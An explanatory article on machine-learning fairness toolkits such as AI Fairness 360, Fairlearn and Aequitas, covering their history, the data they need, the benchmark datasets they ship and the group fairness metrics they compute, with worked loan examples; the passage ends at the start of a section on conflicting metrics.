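# Fairness toolkits: packaged metrics and bias mitigation methods, their use in industry and their limits

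## What fairness toolkits are and why they were built

A fairness toolkit is a software package that helps people check whether a machine-learning model treats some groups worse than others and, in most cases, reduce the difference. It contains fairness metrics, numbers that measure how differently a model or dataset treats groups or similar individuals. It usually also contains mitigation methods, algorithms that change the data, the training or the decisions to improve a fairness metric. The best-known toolkits are IBM's AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and Aequitas, from the University of Chicago. Their makers wanted practitioners, the people who build, test or deploy machine-learning models as a job, to be able to use fairness research without being specialists in it.

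Practitioners can install AI Fairness 360 with a single command. Its *Getting Started* guide divides the contents into datasets, estimators, metrics and detectors. The datasets are public records to practise on, such as a file of US criminal defendants with each person's age, sex, race and earlier offences. Estimators are models with a built-in mitigation method. The metrics compare groups, and the detectors search for subgroups that a model or dataset puts at a particular disadvantage. The package also includes example notebooks (documents that mix explanation with code the reader can run) and a feature that explains what a metric's value means. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* announced three tutorials for the launch, on credit scoring, medical expenditure and the classification of face images by gender.

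Fairlearn offers much the same but puts more emphasis on teaching. Its main measuring tool, described by Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) in *Fairlearn*, takes three columns of data: the true outcomes, the model's predictions and the group each person belongs to. It splits the rows by group and computes any measure the user chooses, such as an error rate, for each group. The maintainers also use the bundled datasets as teaching material, and the user guide describes fairness problems in several datasets that researchers routinely use as benchmarks.

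### The basic terms, with a loan as the example

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It trains a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, on past borrowers' income, debts, occupation and whether they repaid. The classifier gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, here an estimate of the chance of repayment. The bank then sets a threshold, say 0.5, and lends to everyone who scores above it. Moving the threshold changes who gets a loan without changing the model.

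Each decision has four possible outcomes. A true positive is an applicant the bank approves who repays the loan, and a false positive is one it approves who defaults. A false negative is an applicant the bank refuses who would have repaid, and a true negative is one it refuses who would have defaulted. A confusion matrix is a table of these four counts.

To test for fairness, an analyst draws up one confusion matrix for each group defined by a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age. The figures below are invented, on the assumption that the bank could somehow learn what the refused applicants would have done.

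| Applicants | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 aged 40 and over | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 100 aged under 40 | 45 | 15 | 10 | 30 |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome in question. Here 80% of the older applicants would repay, against 60% of the younger. The selection rate, the share that gets the loan, is 80% for the older group and 55% for the younger. The bank might defend that gap by pointing to the base rates. A younger applicant could respond with the true positive rate, the share of those who would have repaid that the bank approved, which is 90% for the older group and 75% for the younger. Both sides are using correct figures. Most of the metrics in a toolkit are differences or ratios of rates like these, and much of the argument about fairness in machine learning is about which rate to compare.

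Deleting age from the bank's records may not solve the problem. Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020) explain in *AI Fairness*, a short book on IBM's toolkit, that removing a protected attribute often fails because other columns are so closely correlated with it that a model can reconstruct it. Their example is Amazon's same-day delivery service. Amazon chose areas by postal code, according to how many paying members lived there, without considering race. Yet in Atlanta, Chicago and four other large US cities, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service.

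Mitigation can happen at three points. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by giving some past borrowers more weight than others. In-processing changes the training itself, so that the algorithm looks for the most accurate model that also keeps, say, the gap in false negative rates under a set limit. Post-processing changes the decisions afterwards, without changing the data or the model. In the loan example, the bank might keep its threshold of 0.5 for older applicants and lower it for younger ones. This suits a model already in use because it requires no retraining. Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), the white paper that introduced that toolkit, describes a practical drawback. The bank must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and in some domains the law forbids it to use that information.

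### From research papers to packages

By 2018 fairness research had produced more definitions and algorithms than an outsider could easily sort through. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that presented IBM's toolkit, cites a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness. It also describes the public dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the program's developer, contested the finding, and Bellamy and colleagues thought the two sides were disagreeing about which fairness metric was the right one. Other researchers had proved that no system can satisfy all the definitions at once. Developers also had to choose among mitigation methods that intervened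 at different stages of a model's life cycle, and Bellamy and colleagues thought that even experts found it hard to know which to use and when.

Some fairness code already existed. FairML, FairTest, Themis and Fairness Measures could detect differences between groups but not reduce them. Themis-ML and Fairness Comparison could do both, though researchers mainly used Fairness Comparison to compare algorithms.

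Developers at Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy released Aequitas in May 2018 to audit models before and after an organisation puts them to use. In *Aequitas*, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) name two kinds of user. Data scientists would run the toolkit while choosing between candidate models. Policymakers would run it before accepting a model from its developers, and again at intervals in case its fairness got worse. The team added a website where policymakers could upload data and receive a report without writing code. Before the release, the team asked both groups to try the toolkit on real projects, and both complained that there were too many metrics and that nothing connected them to the problem at hand. In response, the team worked with policymakers to design the "fairness tree", a decision tree that leads from questions about the problem to a metric.

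IBM's researchers built AI Fairness 360 as a summer project and released it later the same year. Bellamy and colleagues set it three purposes:

- to promote a deeper understanding of fairness metrics and mitigation methods;
- to give researchers and industry a common platform on which to share and compare algorithms;
- to help move algorithms from research into industrial use.

The first version had more than 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms, drawn from eight published papers. The list of metrics is long partly because one pair of rates can yield several of them. For example, dividing one group's selection rate by the other's gives disparate impact, and subtracting one from the other gives statistical parity difference.

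The package mostly added engineering to algorithms that had already been published. Every mitigation method in it takes a dataset in a standard form and returns another in the same form, whether the method works before, during or after training. The commands follow those of scikit-learn, a Python library that many data scientists already use. A practitioner can therefore swap one method for another with few changes to the code and compute the same metrics before and after. The design also helped researchers. Within days of the release, one from outside IBM offered his group's algorithm for inclusion, and he later told the team that adding it had taken little time.

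The toolkit has grown since then, though more slowly than the field. Mahoney and colleagues counted 77 metrics and 10 algorithms in early 2020. That July, IBM moved the project to LF AI, a Linux Foundation body that hosts open-source AI software. The AI Fairness 360 front page on GitHub now lists 15 mitigation methods, and the package is available for R as well as Python. The project's *Algorithms* reference page also lists 15 (four for pre-processing, seven for in-processing and four for post-processing), but the two lists differ slightly. One entry on the reference page only wraps classifiers from another library, and another, which the front page omits, re-ranks lists of candidates.

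Other technology companies also released toolkits. Google's What-If Tool, also released in 2018, is a visual program. Poland (2022), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, describes how a user can edit a single data point, for instance by changing one fact about a loan applicant, and see what the model would then predict. LinkedIn released LiFT, a toolkit for very large datasets, in 2020. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* and described ready-made metrics and mitigation algorithms as the usual main functions of a fairness toolkit.

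### What practitioners needed

The makers of the first toolkits started from the algorithms that researchers had to offer. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) instead asked people in industry what they lacked. It was the first systematic study of this question among commercial product teams. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at 10 large companies, who worked on products such as web search, chatbots, image captioning, speech recognition and tutoring software. They then surveyed 267 practitioners anonymously about the themes from the interviews.

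The sample leans towards people who already cared about fairness. The researchers approached teams whose products had attracted bad press over fairness, and asked participants to pass the invitation on to colleagues. Many interviewees had spent their own time on the problem without much support from management. The study is therefore better evidence of the obstacles motivated people face than of what an average company does. The survey's percentages also need some care, because many questions went only to respondents for whom they were relevant.

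Research and industry agreed on one point, which was that teams wanted to be able to measure fairness. Most interviewees' teams had no fairness metrics to track. Several had searched the research literature for one and found nothing that fitted their product. They often learned of a problem only when customers complained or a newspaper wrote about it. Almost half of the survey respondents who were asked said their team had found possible fairness problems in its products. Among the rest, 80% suspected problems they had not yet detected.

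Researchers and interviewees differed most over data. Researchers had mostly treated the training data as fixed and looked for algorithms to correct the model, while interviewees looked to the data first. Of the survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, the most common remedy. Teams wanted help that mitigation algorithms don't provide, such as deciding which people to collect data from and how many more examples would be enough. One developer of an image captioning system said the team's estimates were often wrong and that it could take two weeks to find out.

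Most published methods for testing fairness also assume that the tester knows each person's sex, race or other protected attribute. Many teams had only coarser information, or none. US companies that make products for schools, for example, are usually not allowed to collect these details. One team working on automated hiring built a tool that guessed sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it. Of the respondents who were asked, 70% said tools for testing fairness without individual-level data on protected attributes would be very or extremely useful.

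Even a team with good data had to know which groups to compare, and the familiar groups were not always the ones that mattered. One technical director suggested that for essay-grading software, the important division might be between native and non-native speakers.

Much of the research dealt with hiring, face recognition and predicting reoffending, where comparing decisions or error rates across groups captures at least part of what fairness means. Practitioners in web search or image captioning more often encountered representational harms, in which a system repeats a demeaning or stereotyped portrayal of a group. One team's captioning system kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both labels with "healthcare professional", which solved the problem without a mitigation algorithm. Another team tried to vary the image results for "CEO", which showed mostly white men,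 but many users disliked the idea of a company "manipulating" what they saw. A metric for the model alone would not have settled much in that case, because the difficulty involved the whole product and what its users expected of it.

Some obstacles, such as the low priority teams gave fairness, were unrelated to tools. Only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, while 36% said it gave none.

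Fairlearn changed course in response to findings of this sort. It began in May 2018 as the code for a research paper on a single in-processing method. Some of the paper's authors then tried to bring the work into industry. According to Microsoft, they found that practitioners usually had more basic fairness problems to deal with before any particular algorithm could help. Practitioners rarely needed to correct a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, the task the method was designed for, but they often needed to assess models for fairness. Miroslav Dudík and Hanna Wallach co-authored the original paper, the study by Holstein and colleagues and the white paper, so the similarity between the findings is not a coincidence. By 2020 assessment and worked examples had become central to Fairlearn, which then had only three mitigation algorithms. The project became independent of Microsoft in 2021.

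### The scope the makers set

None of the three teams presented its toolkit as a general test of fairness. Saleiro and colleagues designed Aequitas for public policy problems in which an agency can act on only a few cases and uses a model to rank them. If the action can hurt people, as an inspection that leads to fines can, the auditor should worry most about those the model selects wrongly. If the action helps people, as housing assistance does, the auditor should worry most about those the model misses.

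Mahoney and colleagues, two of whom helped to create IBM's AI Fairness 360, write that the toolkit belongs in "only a very limited setting", which is narrower than IBM's publicity might suggest. They mean problems of allocation (who gets a loan, a job or a place) or of risk assessment, where the protected attributes are well defined and the goal is some statistical notion of sameness between groups. Even there, they regard the code as a starting point for a wider discussion among the people with a stake in the decision. These limits are compatible with the project's ambition to serve finance, healthcare, hiring and education, since all of those involve allocation, but they are harder to reconcile with the launch tutorial on classifying faces by gender, which does not.

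Fairlearn's developers define its scope by two kinds of harm to groups of people. An allocation harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity, a resource or information. Weerts and colleagues cite software that recommended Black patients for a high-risk care programme less often than equally ill white patients. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one group than for another, as when image software makes more errors on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. The toolkit has no direct remedy for stereotyping, insults, or the over- or underrepresentation of a group, so it would largely not cover the captioning system's labelling of doctors as nurses. Microsoft also placed wider questions of justice and due process outside the toolkit's focus.

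Fairlearn's terminology reflects the same caution. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of its current user guide, uses "sensitive feature" where most of the literature uses "protected attribute". "Protected attribute" comes from anti-discrimination law, and the developers want users to also consider groups that no statute mentions, such as people who are not native speakers of a language. They also avoid the term "debiasing", and Weerts and colleagues state that nobody can fully remove bias from a system or guarantee that it is fair. They add that an assessment sometimes shows that an organisation should not deploy the system.

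The package covers only allocation and quality-of-service harms because, according to the guide, "these are easiest to measure". That is a sensible reason for a software project to begin there, but it has no bearing on how common or serious the other harms are.

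## What the user must supply: outcomes, groups and demographic data

To test a model for fairness, a toolkit's user has to supply up to four things: each person's true outcome, the model's decision or score, each person's group, and which outcome counts as favourable. The toolkit does the calculations but cannot check whether these inputs are right.

True outcomes are harder to get than the loan example suggested. A real bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. It could use its own records to calculate each group's selection rate and precision (the share of approved applicants who repay, which is 90% for the older group and 82% for the younger), but not the true positive rate, because nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. In other fields, the recorded outcome is a substitute for the one that matters. The COMPAS data, for instance, record whether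 the police arrested or charged a defendant again, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

Some metrics, such as selection rate, do not need true outcomes. In the Fairlearn code in *Group Fairness Metrics*, a tutorial on Hilde Weerts's website, the user still passes them in, but the selection rate function ignores them. A model can output scores or yes-or-no decisions. Most comparisons between groups count decisions, so a user who has scores must first choose a threshold, and the measured gap may change with the threshold chosen.

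Bellamy and colleagues define a favourable outcome as one that gives the recipient an advantage, such as getting a loan or not being arrested. The user has to specify which outcome is favourable because many models predict the unfavourable one, and the software cannot detect this. If the user mistakenly marks refusal as favourable in the loan example, the difference between the groups' rates only changes sign, but the ratio changes from 0.69 to 2.25, because the younger group's approval rate is 0.69 times the older group's and its refusal rate is 2.25 times the older group's.

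### Two designs for the data

AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) stores data in its own type of object. To create one, the user names the outcome column and its favourable values, the protected attribute columns, and the "privileged" values of each attribute. Bellamy and colleagues use "privileged" for a group that has historically had a systematic advantage, so the user makes a historical judgement before calculating anything. According to the toolkit's documentation, the standard loader then drops every row with a missing value, converts categories to numbers, and recodes groups and outcomes as 1 or 0.

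One such object is enough to measure the data themselves, for example how far repayment rates in the bank's records differ by age. To test a model, the user needs two, one with the true outcomes and one with the model's predictions. A mitigation method returns an object that links to the previous one and records the method applied, so the user can trace changes to the data.

The recoding can hide differences between groups. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants, 65% of Asian applicants and 35% of Black applicants, and has equal numbers of Asian and Black applicants. If the user names white applicants as privileged, the loader merges the others into one group with an approval rate of 50%. The measured gap is 10 percentage points, although the gap between white and Black applicants is 25. The user can avoid this by comparing the groups separately, but must think to do so. Dropping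 incomplete rows also changes who is in the test. It removes 3,620 of the 48,842 people in the Adult income dataset, one of the examples that come with the toolkit.

Fairlearn takes outcomes, predictions and group labels as three columns in ordinary scikit-learn form. The user can keep five ethnic groups separate, and the predictions can be numbers as well as decisions, so the user could compare the average error of a salary estimate in dollars. The user doesn't have to name a privileged group, because the tool can report the largest difference between any two groups. The user can't tell from that figure which group is worse off, and still has to check the results for each group. IBM later added an interface closer to this design. In a notebook hosted on nbviewer, the features and outcomes are in separate tables, and the row labels contain each person's protected attributes.

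Fairlearn's ready-made measures of demographic parity and equalized odds are for classifiers, and the main dataset type in AI Fairness 360 allows each person only one of two outcomes. Both packages also require people to be sorted into distinct groups. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* acknowledges that some characteristics are continuous, such as the amount of melanin in skin, which matters for face recognition. The user has to divide these into bands, and the choice of bands affects the result. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, tests a theory on German loan data by comparing people aged 25 to 60 with everyone else, which puts students and pensioners in the same group.

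### Several attributes at once

A model may treat women and ethnic minorities acceptably on average but treat women from one minority badly. Fairlearn accepts several protected attributes and calculates a result for every combination, but the groups shrink very quickly as attributes are combined.

A hypothetical lender has 10,000 applicants. Half are women, 4% belong to a particular minority (one of five ethnic groups), a quarter are under 30 (one of four age bands) and a tenth are disabled. For simplicity, the example assumes that these characteristics are unrelated, that 60% of every group would repay and that the true positive rate is 75%. The last column gives the usual 95% margin of error for that rate.

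| Subgroup | Number of subgroups | People in this one | Would repay | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2 | 5,000 | 3,000 | ±1.5 points |
| Women from the minority | 10 | 200 | 120 | ±8 points |
| The same, under 30 | 40 | 50 | 30 | ±15 points |
| The same, disabled | 80 | 5 | 3 | Too few to estimate |

With three attributes, chance could produce a gap as large as the 15 points between older and younger borrowers in the loan example. The largest difference between any two groups becomes especially unreliable, since the most extreme rates tend to come from the smallest groups. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* gives an example in which 18 people fall into six subgroups. The true positive rate is 100% in one subgroup of two people and zero in two others of the same size. In each of the three, only one person truly has the outcome, so that person alone determines the rate. The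 guide strongly advises users to report the number of people in every subgroup.

Fairlearn also lets users split the data by a "control feature", such as income band, and compare groups within each band. This makes sense if a lender expects approval rates to differ by income. However, the split makes the groups even smaller, and Fairlearn's guide urges caution because past discrimination may have affected income itself.

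### When the firm has no demographic data

Comparing outcomes between groups requires a firm to know which group each person belongs to. Holstein and colleagues found in their interviews that many firms do not have this information. Some have never asked for it, and European Union law also restricts what demographic data firms may record and use.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the list, which covers race or ethnicity, political, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data and biometric data used to identify people. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European bank can compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules but needs an exception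 to compare ethnic groups. Explicit consent is one such exception, but the customers who agree may differ from those who refuse.

Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act added a narrow allowance for providers of high-risk AI systems to use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers are the organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name, and high-risk systems include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring. The allowance didn't cover deployers, the organisations that use a system, so a bank that had bought its scoring model could not rely on it.

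The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, deleted that paragraph and put a new Article 4a in its place. The allowance now also covers deployers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The legislators reasoned that deployers' actions can cause bias too, and that systems outside the high-risk category can do harm, such as scoring tools that shut some groups out of public permits or licences. An organisation must meet six conditions:

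- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits on re-use, up-to-date security and measures such as pseudonymisation protect the data;
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
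- its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

Some of these conditions affect the choice of toolkit. Running a package on a bank's own computers complies with the ban on sharing, but uploading customers' ethnicity to an outside audit website probably would not. The makers of Aequitas recommended repeating audits, but the deletion rule makes this harder because the bank may no longer have the group labels.

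Article 4a does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias, though other parts of the Act require providers of high-risk systems to do so. The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, but the amendment's preamble lets the allowance apply earlier so that providers can prepare. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep the allowance clearly limited and its use strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict necessity test. The GDPR may also change. Member states agreed their position on a separate data law in October, according to netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

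The allowance is useful to a firm that already has the data or can collect them, but it does not require customers to reveal their ethnicity.

### Guessing the group

A firm without group labels may try to infer them. First names often suggest sex, surnames can suggest ethnicity, and so can postcodes where ethnic groups live apart. A well-known American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the last two. Regulators in the US have used it to examine lenders. For each group it multiplies two figures from census data, then scales the results so that they add up to 1:

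P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and the applicant lives in an area with 0.1% of the country's As and 0.4% of its Bs. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.06% for A and 0.16% for B, so the applicant has a 27% chance of belonging to A and a 73% chance of belonging to B. The method assumes that, within a group, surname has no connection with where people live.

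Errors in these guesses make the measured gap too large or too small, depending on who is mislabelled. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with approval rates of 80% and 55%, a true gap of 25 points. If the method mislabels a random fifth of each group, the approval rate is 75% among people labelled A and 60% among those labelled B, so the measured gap is 15 points. Random errors like these mix the groups and make a model look fairer than it is.

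Errors from postcodes are unlikely to be random. Suppose half of group B live in areas where most people belong to B, and the bank approves 40% of them. The other half live in mixed, richer areas, and the bank approves 70%. A postcode-based method labels only the first half as B and counts the second half as A. The measured rates are then 40% for B and about 77% for A, a gap of 37 points instead of the true 25. An auditor who has only the guessed labels cannot tell which kind of error the method has made. A sample of people with known groups would help, but collecting one raises the original difficulty of obtaining demographic data.

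*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) proposes quantification, in which the auditor estimates how many members of each group are among, say, the approved applicants, without guessing each person's group. This suits fairness metrics because they need only group totals, but the method too must learn from some data in which people's groups are known. One of the paper's three test datasets, on credit card defaults in Taiwan, represents a bank auditing a tool it uses internally.

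A European firm that guesses people's demographic data may still be subject to the GDPR's restrictions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a special category can count as special-category data.

### The datasets that come with the toolkits

Public datasets avoid these obstacles because they already include group labels, which is one reason researchers and toolkit makers rely on them. The first version of AI Fairness 360 came with seven: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank's marketing records and three versions of a US survey of medical spending. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 200 datasets, found that Adult, COMPAS and German Credit were the most popular in fairness research, and questioned whether any of the three was suitable as a general benchmark.

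The Adult dataset comes from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it, and objected mainly to the $50,000 threshold. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and 76% of all earners, 88% of Black people and 89% of women had incomes below $50,000. A model that predicted a low income for every woman would be right about nine times in ten. A standard model is more accurate for women (92.7%) and Black people (91.4%) than overall (85%), whereas models often perform worse for disadvantaged groups.

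To find out how much the income threshold mattered, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset from the original survey with incomes in dollars. They varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000 and applied three mitigation methods. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000. Someone who tests a method only on Adult may therefore underestimate how much accuracy they would lose by making predictions fairer at a more typical threshold.

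German Credit has only 1,000 rows and, more fundamentally, no column for sex. AI Fairness 360 therefore derives sex from codes for personal status, as Snyk's *How to use the aif360.datasets.StandardDataset function in aif360* shows. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping found errors in the dataset's documentation and published a corrected version, South German Credit. In that version, one code covers both single men and women who are or have been married. Nobody can reliably recover an applicant's sex from it, so comparisons of men and women based on these codes mean little.

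Ding and colleagues offered a replacement for Adult. Their software package, folktables, draws on a much larger census survey and defines five prediction tasks, covering income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and commuting time. The income task alone has about 1.7 million people for 2018. Users can choose a state and a year. Fairness results varied greatly between states, and a model trained in one state could become more or less fair in another. Fairlearn now includes the income data. According to its *ACSIncome* page, the dataset gives income as a number, so users can set their own threshold.

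Researchers have partly moved away from the older benchmarks. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses 120 tasks from the newer census data as its main test and the older benchmarks as an extra check. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) presents FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets in a common format, and *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses 36 of them. The collection is less varied than its size suggests because it includes three versions of COMPAS and four of German Credit, counting Grömping's correction.

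The old datasets are still the most common. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found Adult in 48 of the studies it reviewed, German Credit in 37 and COMPAS in 30. Toolkits help keep them in use. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* takes all three from AI Fairness 360 and cites reproducibility as the reason, since the package gives every researcher the same prepared version.

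## The fairness metrics that toolkits calculate

A toolkit can compare groups once it has outcomes, decisions and group labels. The result depends heavily on which fairness metric the user picks, because a model can satisfy one common metric perfectly and fail the others.

Suppose another bank receives 100 loan applications from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 applicants would repay, and in group B, 40 would. The bank's model approves 60 people in A, of whom 48 would repay, and 30 people in B, of whom 24 would. As before, the example assumes we know whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

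| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positives) | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, would default (false positives) | 12 | 6 |
| Refused, would repay (false negatives) | 12 | 16 |
| Refused, would default (true negatives) | 28 | 54 |

### Four ways to compare the groups

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. In symbols, where P means probability and the vertical bar means "given":

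P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

The *Common fairness metrics* page of Fairlearn's user guide gives two measures of how far a model is from demographic parity. The demographic parity difference is the highest group selection rate minus the lowest, and the demographic parity ratio is the lowest divided by the highest. If a bank approves 60% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B, the difference is 0.3 and the ratio is 0.5. Equal rates would give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1.

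Demographic parity does not depend on who would repay, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to it for this reason. First, a bank could choose applicants carefully in group A and at random in group B, and still satisfy the metric as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. Second, a perfect model fails the metric whenever the groups' base rates differ. In this example, a model that approved exactly the people who would repay would select 60% of A and 40% of B.

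The second objection assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate and that the difference between the groups is acceptable. According to Fairlearn's guide, demographic parity makes sense when one of those assumptions fails, for instance because past managers underrated women or because heavy policing raised a district's recorded crime. The guide also warns that overall rates can mislead. In 1973 men who applied to graduate school at Berkeley were more likely to get in than women, but women applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into. Only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, and six showed a bias against men.

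Hardt and his co-authors proposed two metrics that do use the true outcomes. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

Equalized odds requires this and also equal false positive rates:

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

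A perfect model satisfies both. The bank's model satisfies neither, because it approves 80% of the good borrowers in A but 60% of those in B, and 30% of the defaulters in A but 10% of those in B.

Predictive parity reverses the question and looks at the people the bank approved. It requires equal precision:

P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B)

Of the people the bank approved, 80% would repay in each group, so the model passes.

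| Metric | Rate compared | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 0.50 |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.75 |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.75 |
| | False positive rate | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 0.33 |
| Predictive parity | Precision | 80% | 80% | 0 | 1.00 |

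The bank's approvals are equally reliable in both groups, but it is twice as likely to refuse a creditworthy applicant from group B as one from group A (40% against 20%). A check of overall accuracy would not have revealed this difference, since the model is right about 76% of applicants in A and 78% in B.

### Two summaries of the same gap

Equalized odds involves two gaps, so developers who want a single number must decide how to combine them. By default Fairlearn returns the larger gap and ignores its direction. AIF360 has a metric called average odds difference, which subtracts the privileged group's rates from the other group's and averages the results with their signs. If A is the privileged group, and TPR and FPR stand for the true and false positive rates:

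average odds difference = ½ × [(FPR of B − FPR of A) + (TPR of B − TPR of A)]

For the loan model, Fairlearn calculates 0.2 and AIF360 −0.2. The minus sign also shows that the bank approves group B less often.

Now suppose the model approved 30 of the 60 defaulters in group B instead of six. It would approve 60% of B's good borrowers and 50% of its bad ones, so it would barely distinguish between them. The true positive gap is still −20 points, but the false positive gap is now +20. Fairlearn's figure stays at 0.2, while AIF360's average becomes zero, which according to its documentation "indicates equality of odds".

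Fairlearn's developers objected to this cancelling in a GitHub discussion. They added an option to their own metric that averages the absolute gaps, and one of them advised users to look at the two rates separately. AIF360 also offers an average of absolute gaps and a version that uses the largest gap, so its users can avoid the problem if they know about it.

### Individuals and overall inequality

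Group metrics are averages and can miss unfairness between two people in the same group. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people alike. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues expressed the idea as an inequality in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011):

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is how much they differ in ways that matter for the decision. M(x) and M(y) are their chances of each outcome, and D measures how far apart those chances are. If two applicants differ by 0.05, for example, their chances of a loan may differ by at most five percentage points. A bank could satisfy the rule by giving everyone the same chance, so the proposed method searches for the most accurate model that satisfies it.

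The difficulty is choosing d, the measure of similarity between people, because somebody has to decide how much extra income makes up for a missed payment. Hardt, a co-author of the earlier paper, later acknowledged with other colleagues that a suitable measure can be hard to find. AIF360 includes a simpler metric, consistency, which checks whether people with similar data get similar results. This assumes that the columns in the dataset are the right measure of similarity, which is the point in dispute.

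AIF360 also borrows a measure from economics, the Theil index, which economists use for inequality of income. Speicher and colleagues proposed using indices of this kind in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018). The first step is to give each person a "benefit". In AIF360, someone who gets the correct decision has a benefit of 1, someone the bank approves wrongly has 2, and someone it refuses wrongly has 0. If bᵢ is person i's benefit, μ the average benefit and n the number of people:

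Theil index = (1/n) × Σ (bᵢ/μ) × ln(bᵢ/μ)

The index is zero when everyone has the same benefit. In the loan example, 154 people have a benefit of 1, 18 have 2 and 28 have 0, which gives an index of about 0.18.

The index is exactly the sum of inequality within groups and inequality between them. To find the between-group part, the analyst replaces each person's benefit with their group's average, which is 1.0 in A and 0.9 in B, and recalculates the index. The result is about 0.0014, less than 1% of the total. An auditor who looked only at that figure would see little sign that the model wrongly refuses good borrowers twice as often in B as in A. The benefit values are also debatable, since a person who defaults on a loan may end up worse off than someone who never got one.

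### How a few counts become 70 metrics

The first version of AIF360 had 71 metrics, but most of them are calculated from the same few numbers. For a yes-or-no decision, a group's base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate determine all its other rates. The loan example therefore has six independent numbers, three for each group.

The list of metrics is long because the four counts in a confusion matrix yield about a dozen rates. AIF360 can calculate most of these for everyone, for the privileged group or for the unprivileged group, and can then take the difference or ratio between the two groups. Bellamy and colleagues call functions such as difference and ratio "metametrics" because they act on other metrics. Other versions use the model's scores instead of its decisions. Some metrics are listed under more than one name. Recall and sensitivity both mean the true positive rate,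 and "equal opportunity difference" means the true positive rate difference.

Two metrics can also contain the same information but produce different ratios between groups. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so if groups A and B have true positive rates of 80% and 60%, their false negative rates are 20% and 40%. The gap is 20 percentage points with either metric, but the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.75 for true positives and 2 for false negatives.

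Fairlearn has fewer ready-made metrics, but Weerts and colleagues describe a function that lets users build new ones from any performance measure.

Bellamy and colleagues defend their long list of metrics by arguing that no single metric suits every context. But when they tested mitigation methods on the Adult data, the four metrics they plotted seemed to be correlated. Two were based on selection rates and two on true and false positive rates. None compared precision, the measure that gives a different result from the others for the loan model.

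### Why the metrics conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that precision, base rate and error rates are mathematically linked, so better engineering would not necessarily have let the loan model pass every test.

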